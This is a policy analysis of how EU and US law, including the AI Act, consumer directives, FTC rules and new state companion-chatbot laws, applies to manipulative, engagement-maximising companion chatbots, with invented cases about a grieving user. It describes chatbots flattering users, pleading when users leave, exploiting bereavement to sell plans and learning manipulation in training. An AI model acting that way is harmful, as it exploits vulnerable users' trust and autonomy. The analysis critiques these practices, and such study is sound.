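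Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract the company offered to bidders in November contained none of them. The court could still impose such terms when it approves a sale.

On 2 December the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would take over the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million, and Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The new owner would receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories so that those users could continue their conversations, but it would not receive the accounts or data of users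 under 18.

Both deals still need the court's approval. A hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and completion is expected around the end of the month. If the sale goes through, the new owner will have to earn more from each adult user or spend less on each reply. It could earn more by making the app more useful, or by selling harder to people already attached to its characters.

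## The tests in general consumer and AI law

If a new owner of Character.AI pushed sales harder on emotionally attached users, regulators could use consumer laws that long predate companion chatbots and, in the European Union, the AI Act. None of these laws bans warmth, persuasion or long conversations in themselves. To win a case under any of them, a regulator must prove every element the law requires, however distasteful the practice.

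### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, a regulator must show that:

1. A company markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
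3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. It doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make informed decisions. The regulator must show that:

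1. A company markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to distort behaviour. In its guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, the European Commission interprets the word "purposefully" loosely, even though the word seems to require intent. The Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it.

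They also distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation. A lawful persuader may appeal to emotion but is open about the aim, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to weigh it and refuse. Manipulation usually relies on covert techniques that undermine a person's autonomy, a standard close to the hidden-influence test in philosophy. Under the Act's preamble, common advertising practices that comply with other laws are not manipulative in themselves.

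Significant harm is the hardest element to prove in most chatbot cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. One of the guidelines' examples is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 5(1) was not designed with such relationships in mind. The example shows that the Commission thinks the article can cover them, at least when the harm is grave. It does not settle whether attachment alone would count as significant harm.

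The guidelines interpret "social or economic situation" narrowly. Extreme poverty counts, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone may experience it. A company that exploits lonely people could still break the ban on manipulation.

### Unfair commercial practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to anyone who sells to consumers, and it doesn't require significant harm. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if:

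1. It falls short of professional diligence, the care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field.
2. It materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to.

The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if false or missing information is likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. For an aggressive practice, an authority must show that:

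1. The trader used harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure.
2. This significantly impaired the average consumer's freedom of choice, or was likely to.
3. It led, or was likely to lead, to a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have taken.

In judging the pressure, the authority considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

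The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but can still have cognitive biases, as the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024). The authority instead considers the average member of a group if that group is clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen that the practice was likely to distort only that group's behaviour.

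Dividing consumers into average and vulnerable works badly for a system that adapts to each user. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that vulnerability depends on circumstances such as exhaustion, distress or loneliness. People tell chatbots about these circumstances, whereas a shop has to infer them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of its simulated users would look fair under the average-consumer test. An authority would have to identify those 2% as a group before it could apply the more protective standard.

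Transactional decisions include whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also includes decisions to keep using a service, for example by scrolling, so the directive can cover some engagement features. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that addictive design can be unfair under the directive, but that authorities must decide this case by case.

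### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The wording that best fits a manipulative conversation is in the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 25 requires neither a purchase nor significant harm. Its elements are:

1. The company provides an online platform.
2. It designs, organises or operates its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.
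3. Neither the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive nor the EU's data-protection regulation already covers the practice.

Most chatbots don't meet the first element, because an online platform stores information for users and spreads it to the public at their request, while a conversation with a chatbot is private. An app with a gallery of user-made characters may be partly a platform, but a regulator would still have to show that Article 25 covers users' private chats with those characters. Small companies are exempt. Even where the article applies, the third element excludes many sales tactics.

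### Where the Digital Fairness Act stands

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both agree to it, and it would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements across the EU.

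The table sets out the proposed changes that matter most for chatbots.

| Limit of current law | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms | Article 10 would ban manipulative design by every trader with an online interface |
| The 2005 directive does not mention continued use among transactional decisions | Article 3(3) would include it |
| The test for vulnerable consumers refers to infirmity, age or credulity | Article 5(3) would cover a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement |
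| No specific rule covers features that encourage compulsive use | Article 17 would let users switch them off |

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see the changes on continued use and vulnerability as consolidating how lawyers already read the directive, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The off switch is newer. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text before this proposal and a September proposal on children's safety.

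Article 17 mentions autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions. A draft that journalists saw two days earlier covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating a relationship, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea, partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in to these features.

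An off switch is simpler for autoplay than for a chatbot's manner, which affects every sentence the chatbot writes. A company could offer a plainer style, but many users might prefer flattery, as most of Ibrahim's participants did. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will use the switch as a defence against charges of manipulation, and wants lawmakers to rule this out.

The proposal would also blacklist ten deceptive designs, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion chatbot that pleads with a departing user every night might fall under that item, but a single "before you go" message might not. Free trials could not become paid plans unless the customer actively accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*.

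### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces a 1914 law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Its tests for the two differ. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
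3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair if:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Neither test requires proof that the company intended harm. A small loss to many people can be a substantial injury. But the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness treats money, health and safety as the usual kinds of injury, and says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which is a serious obstacle for a case about attachment to a chatbot. The statement is more helpful to such a case on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, because it recognises undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as cancer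 patients sold fraudulent cures.

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". A regulator must show that the interface has this effect. Under the state's regulations, intent is relevant but not decisive. The definition would cover many of the tactics described so far, but it doesn't ban manipulation in general. Its legal consequence is that agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent under the privacy law.

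### How the FTC built its case against Amazon

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other benefits. The suit relied on the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online sales and subscriptions. The 2010 law requires a company whose subscription renews automatically to disclose the terms clearly before it takes billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

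The FTC had evidence on each requirement:

- **Disclosure:** The order of the checkout pages showed when Amazon asked for billing details and when it gave the terms. In September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled before the trial that Amazon had broken the law by taking the details first.
- **Consent:** The FTC alleged that some buttons did not make clear that the customer was joining Prime. In internal documents, staff called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".
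- **Cancellation:** The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and 15 options in a process that Amazon staff had named "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about a long war.

Amazon settled a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, and to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The case ended without a decision on the FTC's claims, except for the judge's ruling on disclosure.

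The refunds average about $43 a customer, so a practice that costs each person little can still lead to a very large case. In this case, the FTC could count clicks, point to a charge on a bank statement and show the court screens that many customers had seen. But if a chatbot talked each subscriber out of cancelling in different words, the FTC would need a large sample of conversations, or records of what the company had instructed or trained the chatbot to do.

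### What followed the companion inquiry

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and protect children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

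Answers to these questions could provide much of the evidence outsiders lack, such as whether a company tested farewell messages and what it measured. But as of early December 2026, the FTC is not known to have published a report from the inquiry or brought a case based on it.

The FTC has since opened an investigation into AI companies, but its link to companions is unclear. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. The investigation began that summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, but neither broadcaster described the conduct being investigated. In October the FTC issued subpoenas over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety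 incidents*. These reports are weak evidence that the companion inquiry has led to enforcement.

### A bereavement and a paid plan

In an invented case, Ruth, who is 45, tells a companion app that her husband has died. The companion replies that it loves her and asks what he was like. Ten minutes later, it offers a plan for $12 a month "so that I can remember him with you". Ruth buys it.

Suppose the free version really does delete its memories after a week and the paid plan keeps them. The payment screen shows the price and renewal terms, and Ruth can cancel in two clicks. The company instructs the model to mention the plan whenever a user describes a death. The table gives a likely reading of these facts under each test, assuming the law in question applies to the company.

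| Test | Does the sale meet the test for a violation? | Deciding point | Evidence that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | No | $12 a month is not significant harm | Records of serious psychological or financial harm |
| AI Act, vulnerability | No | Grief is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and the harm is too small | The app exploits users' age or disability and causes significant harm |
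| EU directive, misleading practice | No | The offer is true | A test in which the free version also remembers him |
| EU directive, aggressive practice | Probably | The company knowingly uses a grave misfortune to sell | Sales figures showing that the timing makes no difference |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | The chat is private, and the EU directive covers the sale | Little: the directive would cover the sale even on a platform |
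| FTC, deception | Probably not | The company describes the plan accurately | Research showing that grieving users believe the companion loves them and buy for that reason |
| FTC, unfairness | Probably not | Ruth can refuse, and she gets a service for her money | Evidence that grieving users cannot reasonably resist, and that many regret paying |
| California's dark-pattern definition | No | The offer concerns a purchase, not a privacy choice | A "remember him" button that also permits the use of her chats for advertising |

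The case that this is an aggressive practice is good but not certain. The companion first told Ruth it loved her, then made paying seem like a way of not losing her husband again. However, undertakers also sell to grieving people, and few people would call that alone exploitation, because the family needs a funeral. The company could likewise argue that this was the right time to mention the plan, because Ruth had just told the app something she wouldn't want it to forget.

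An A/B test would help decide the matter. Suppose 12% of bereaved users buy the plan when the offer comes at once, but only 5% do when the company waits a week. That would be strong evidence that at least seven in every 100 users who got the immediate offer bought a plan they would have declined a week later. It wouldn't prove that grief had impaired their judgement, since some of them might have cared less about the app's memory a week later.

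The company's instructions also show that it planned to sell to bereaved people. If the model had made the offer without such instructions, the company could say that nobody there knew about the death. An authority might then rely on the general clause and argue that a diligent company would have tested how its chatbot sells to grieving people.

The Digital Fairness Act would count a grave misfortune as a vulnerability, making it easier to judge the offer from a bereaved user's position.

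### Lost time and attachment

Now suppose the app is free and makes no offer. Ruth talks to it every night, and its affectionate questions keep her up half an hour later than she intended. After a year she sees her sister less often and would be distressed to lose the companion.

She has lost about 180 hours, worth about $1,800 at $10 an hour, while the paid plan would have cost her $144. Yet regulators would find a case about the plan much easier, because the payment has a date and an amount. The $1,800 is also too high if she enjoyed some of those hours, and only she knows how many she enjoyed.

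Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to legal definitions, which focus on practices that lead people to exchange something of value, such as money or data. Design researchers also count psychological harm that builds up gradually. Most of the tests above require either a distorted transaction or a serious injury, and Ruth's year with the free app doesn't clearly involve either.

The European directive comes closest to covering engagement-maximising design, if continuing to chat counts as a transactional decision. But an authority must still show that the app fell short of professional diligence and that the average consumer would otherwise have stopped chatting. An experiment like De Freitas's on farewell messages could prove the second point.

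These tests are harder to apply to attachment, because a regulator could prove that a design causes attachment and still fail to prove significant harm, as Kirk's trial of warm chatbots suggests. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for harm that may emerge only over time, but the tests above don't specify either.

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the European Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act and accompanying measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU, across all digital products.

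### The view that existing law is enough

Regulators and courts have already applied existing law to companion apps and engagement features. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million under the EU's general privacy rules. The K.G.M. jury applied ordinary negligence law to addictive features. The 2005 directive is broad enough to cover tactics that nobody had thought of when it passed. Its standard of "professional diligence" can change with the products, while a new list of banned designs could go out of date. New rules also overlap with old ones and cost honest companies money.

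The EU's own review gives this view some support. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a 2024 assessment of three consumer directives found that the core laws remained relevant but had only partly achieved their aims. People who want new legislation cite the unmet aims, but the finding that the laws remain relevant can also be used to argue for better enforcement.

A related objection is that "addictive design" is a bad legal category. In a statement from ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy think tank, Patrick Grady argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might include books and television. Grady is right that calling these designs "addictive" goes beyond the evidence. But a regulator doesn't need a medical diagnosis to show that a chatbot kept people talking after they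 said they were leaving. A rule about that behaviour would be narrower and easier to test than one about addiction.

In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue for new law because manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and because companies know far more than their users. If they are right, suing over one design at a time will be slow. The FTC took more than two years to go from complaint to settlement with Amazon, even with quantitative evidence. JCOTS adds that commercial chatbots lack independent safety tests and incident reports. Laws that regulators enforce only after a complaint do little to produce either.

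Existing law seems adequate for Ruth's paid plan, at least in the EU, as long as an authority can get the company's instructions and sales tests. It is much less adequate for her year with the free app. Better enforcement would help with lost time, but even with every record, a regulator would still have to decide how much attachment counts as harm. Several legislatures have avoided that question by regulating particular features of companion chatbots, especially for minors.

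## Laws written for chatbots and young users

The main US state laws on chatbots list things a company can check, such as how often a reminder appears, whether notifications are on by default and whether the chatbot claims to have feelings. They don't define when a product is too engaging, so a regulator doesn't have to prove how much attachment counts as harm. But many of the listed items also occur in good tutoring and in kind replies to distressed children.

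By September 2026, 12 states had laws on companion chatbots, and nine of those laws take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws of any kind by the end of July, and almost 100 bills introduced during the year. New York added a much stricter law in October.

### Two tests that did not survive

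A July 2025 version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging more use, according to *SB 243*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines. The version that became law that October, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains neither requirement. Late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters, according to a further analysis from the California Legislature.

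Connecticut dropped a similar ban. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* reports that an earlier text of the bill covered "variable ratio or variable interval reinforcement schedules", but the companion rules in the final law don't mention them. Some other states require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative engagement when users are minors, and Tobey and colleagues give points and rewards as examples.

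Connecticut also dropped its best-known test from the law it enacted. The earlier text barred companies from offering minors a companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harms, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). Tobey and colleagues still describe this test as the law, but the enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), instead requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the harms.

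The change matters because a chatbot that encouraged self-harm once in ten million replies would still be capable of it, so the earlier test, taken literally, could have kept every companion chatbot away from minors. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), partly because he feared it would amount to a total ban. Connecticut's final wording has the opposite weakness, because it demands little if the industry's standards are low, and there is no accepted standard for how often a chatbot may plead with a child not to leave.

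The table compares five laws. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text of California's second law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that New York's older companion law, Article 47, carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The wording of New York's new law comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

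| Law | Start date | Wording or duty that bears most on engagement | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Regular notices to all users that the companion is AI | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Reminds known minors to take a break "at least every three hours" | Injured users can sue |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | 1 January 2027 | "any manipulative technique that is intended to extend interaction" with a minor | Attorney general |
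| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Replies to minors that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | "Discouraging the child from taking breaks" | Public prosecutors; up to $15,000 per affected child. Harmed children can also sue |

### Notices, reminders and time limits

All 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. In Connecticut, if a reasonable person might think a companion was human, the notice must either stay on the screen or reappear every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that companies may use the hourly notice for everyone.

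SB 243 adds a reminder to take a break, but it appears only after three hours of continuous chat, so few children are likely to see it. The children in Ofcom's British study who used ChatGPT spent about an hour a month on it.

In the first half of 2027, companies in California may have no duty under either SB 243 or SB 1119 to remind children to take a break. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, but most of SB 1119's own duties don't begin until 1 July 2027. SB 1119 sets no separate start date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January.

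SB 1119 sets defaults that only a parent with a linked account can change. A child gets at most one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all of a company's companions. Notifications are off, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into the next, although users aged 16 and over can reopen saved chats.

Judging by Ofcom's recordings, a two-hour limit would rarely affect a typical child but would affect some of the heaviest users, who are the main concern. Those users could get round it by opening another company's app.

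SB 1119 also prohibits dark patterns in the controls it requires. A usage reminder that makes the option to stay more prominent than the option to leave, like the ChatGPT reminder that Joshi and colleagues criticised, could therefore be illegal if a company showed it to a child.

### Banned replies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law prohibits 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. Nine of these features are kinds of reply. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, present something as its personal opinion, flatter the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or encourage secrecy or isolation. The attorney general can prohibit other features that simulate companionship or deceive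 minors.

SB 1119 lists 14 kinds of reply that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include simulated romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the companion for emotional support, and asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Connecticut has a similar rule on purchases. The offer Ruth accepted in the earlier invented case would be legally risky in either state if the app made it to a bereaved 15-year-old.

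Connecticut's list of eight manipulative techniques includes faking loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave. The techniques count only if someone intends them to extend the interaction, and intent is hard to establish when a model learned the behaviour in training. A company whose chatbot had learned to plead from reading romantic fiction could say that nobody intended it. That defence would be weaker if the company had tested the pleas, seen that they lengthened chats and kept them.

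New York and Connecticut also have clauses that explicitly restrict optimising for engagement, but both are narrow. New York prohibits replies that "optimize user engagement" only if those replies override the chatbot's safety guardrails, and Connecticut prohibits optimising engagement only in ways that disregard the state's other rules for minors. In both states, a company could still train a chatbot to have longer conversations with 15-year-olds, as long as its replies avoided everything else the state's law prohibits.

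The laws differ most in how they treat a single bad reply. California requires "reasonable measures", so a company that tests its chatbot carefully has a defence if the chatbot still gives a bad reply. New York's definition applies if a banned feature appears "at any point" in an interaction. If a chatbot sent minors in New York a million replies a day, 100 of them flattering, and each of those 100 counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. The attorney general is unlikely to seek that much, but the company can't be sure.

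### Finding out who is a child

Rules for minors depend on companies knowing which users are minors. SB 243's extra duties apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives the company a reason not to find out. Connecticut's duties also apply when a company "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

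New York effectively requires an age check for everyone who wants the adult version. Until more detailed rules are in force, a company can accept a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the data collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep them.

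Under SB 1119, companies can get a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, or skip the check and give everyone the child protections.

### How the rules treat ordinary help

No court has yet interpreted these rules, so the table gives likely readings of the three texts. In each case, a general-purpose assistant sends the message to a 14-year-old.

| Message or action | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 | Connecticut |
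|---|---|---|---|
| "I think you did a great job on that answer" | At risk: a personal opinion, and perhaps flattery | Allowed, unless the praise is out of proportion | Allowed, unless the praise is excessive and meant to prolong the chat |
| "I'm glad you told me", followed by a crisis line's number | The number is fine; "glad" suggests an emotion | The number is fine; "glad" may count as claiming emotion | Allowed |
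| A warning based on an allergy the child mentioned yesterday | Probably banned | Allowed: safety information is exempt | Allowed |
| "Before you go, one more thing" | No clause clearly covers it | Possibly banned, as discouraging a break | Possibly banned, if meant to discourage a break |
| "I'll be so lonely without you" | Banned | Banned | Banned, if meant to keep the child talking |

The example of praising a good answer comes from *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo by The Business Council, a New York business group, opposing an earlier draft. That draft would also have stopped chatbots from using the words "I", "my" and "me". Legislators removed this rule but kept the one on personal opinions. California's wording on praise, "disproportionate to the context", is vaguer than New York's but much better for a tutor, because pupils need to be told when they are right.

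New York's rule on characters could also affect teaching. It bars chatbots from suggesting that they are a "fictional individual or character that is human", so a chatbot French tutor that plays a waiter so a pupil can practise ordering lunch seems to break the law. The rule makes more sense for a companion chatbot that poses as a boyfriend, but the text doesn't distinguish between the two.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York bars the chatbot from using health or personal information that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule could also cause a chatbot to miss a suicide risk, for example if a teenager confided on Monday that they wanted to die and asked an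 ambiguous question about medicines on Tuesday. California exempts information necessary for the child's safety, and New York would do well to copy that exemption.

All three states allow crisis referrals. S9051B leaves Article 47 in force, including its duty to refer users at risk of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. SB 1119's list of banned replies doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving children suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying. Connecticut also requires referrals, but it restricts "mental health services" for minors, including counselling and crisis intervention. Its exception for chatbots designed to deliver these services requires clinical best practices and clear lines of accountability. A general-purpose assistant could therefore give a child a crisis line's number but would take a legal risk by counselling the child itself.

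The exemptions for teaching vary widely. Connecticut excludes a "narrowly tailored educational tool" for schools that follows the curriculum and doesn't offer open-ended companionship. California's definition covers only chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which probably leaves out most single-subject tutors. New York exempts tools for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance, but generally only if they can't discuss anything else. A tutor that discusses only maths might qualify. None of the three laws exempts ChatGPT just because a child is using it for homework.

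These laws deal less clearly with the curiosity hook ("one more thing") than with expressions of loneliness, although the hook kept people talking longer than any other farewell message in De Freitas's experiments. It contains no claim of emotion, flattery or open request to stay. A rule against withholding information to delay a user who has said goodbye would cover it, and would rarely affect a tutor.

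### Colorado, Congress, China and Australia

Some states have yet to settle the details of their laws. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues think the rules may shape how the state enforces its law from 2027.

Congress has done much less. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Neither is known to have become law. A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety. JCOTS says this exemption is why several states concentrated on minors.

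A House bill from July 2026, the Addictive Design Act, would stop companies from offering minors chatbots with features the bill treats as potentially addictive. IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026) lists typing bubbles, avatars, memory of earlier chats and conversations of more than two hours. Ordinary messaging apps also show typing bubbles, and it isn't obvious that they do much harm. The bill's research section looks more useful. Companies would have to give data to researchers funded by the bill's grant programme, or pay up to $10 million if they refused. This could provide many of the missing figures on how design affects children.

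In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that came closer to banning engagement-maximising design itself. Under the draft, companies offering human-like AI services could not make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The draft also called for services to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, give them an easy way to leave, and get a guardian's consent before a minor used the service for emotional companionship. A rule about design goals, like Klenk's test, is hard to apply without internal documents.

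Australia's codes, which the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025, mainly concern content. They require services, including companion chatbots, to protect children from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm. A chatbot could comply with them and still keep a child awake with harmless stories.

### Objections and replies

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's vague wording raises free-speech concerns, as Brinsa reports. The ban on personal opinions looks especially vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it depends on what a reply expresses. The preliminary order in the Garcia case leaves open whether chatbot output counts as speech. JCOTS recommends that laws target design features instead of content. Such laws should be easier to defend, but courts have blocked a one-hour daily limit on social media in Virginia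 and mandatory social media warnings in Colorado, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Companies could bring similar challenges to California's time limits and to mandatory notices on chatbots.

Age checks reduce privacy for adults as well as children. An adult in New York who wants a chatbot that plays a character must first prove their age, perhaps to a company they don't trust. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device, which apps would have to check. California's use of age brackets from the operating system is fairly close to this. New York's deletion rule reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't help people who don't want their age checked at all.

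Ambrose also warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance. Companies could follow the strictest rule everywhere, which works for notices but less well for memory, because a company that followed New York's rule nationwide would have to drop the allergy warning even in states that allow it. Companies could instead vary the product by state, at some expense. The patchwork is a good argument for a federal law, but it doesn't do much to justify leaving children without any rules until Congress passes one.

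The American Innovators Network argued that a sister bill to SB 1119 would be too costly for small companies, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said the bill did too little, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*. SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. This helps start-ups, but it also exempts most companies that specialise in companion chatbots. Character.AI, whose revenue was running at about $64 million a year in August 2026, would be exempt even if it let minors chat freely again.

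The most serious practical objection is that companies will respond by removing useful features. Tech:NYC says that New York's law could force them to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. Supporters reply in Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that general-purpose chatbots can cause the same harms as companions, and that children move from homework to personal topics. The surveys of minors support this, so exempting every general-purpose assistant would be a mistake. But that doesn't justify banning ChatGPT from telling a child that an answer was good. California's law covers general-purpose assistants while allowing proportionate praise and safety-related memory, so it is better than New York's for ordinary help.

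Michal Luria, one of the CDT researchers, makes a different objection to rules based on disclosure. She told Karpas that very few users don't know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing doesn't change how people's brains respond. If she is right, hourly notices give nearly all users information they already have. The case of the man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot suggests that some users still don't know. Connecticut addresses cases like his more directly by requiring reasonable measures to stop a companion from contradicting its own disclosure. A notice is easy to add, but legislators shouldn't count it as protection against attachment.

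### Which rules researchers have tested

None of the trials described so far tested these laws. The related experiments, all on adults, give limited support to rules against chatbots claiming to have feelings, flattering users or pressuring them when they say goodbye, but little support to New York's 12-hour memory rule. New York's list also restricts opinions and questions about feelings, which could push companies toward the coldest setting in Kirk's trial, and that setting made some goodbyes worse.

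The trials provide no direct evidence on hourly notices, break reminders, age checks, parental controls or two-hour limits. A daily limit is a much milder change than the two-week break in Zhao's trial, so that trial's results can't be applied to it. California could learn more about time limits by randomly assigning some families a 90-minute default and others the standard two hours. This would be a better test than comparing children whose parents keep the two-hour default with children whose parents lift it, because parents who lift it probably differ in other ways.
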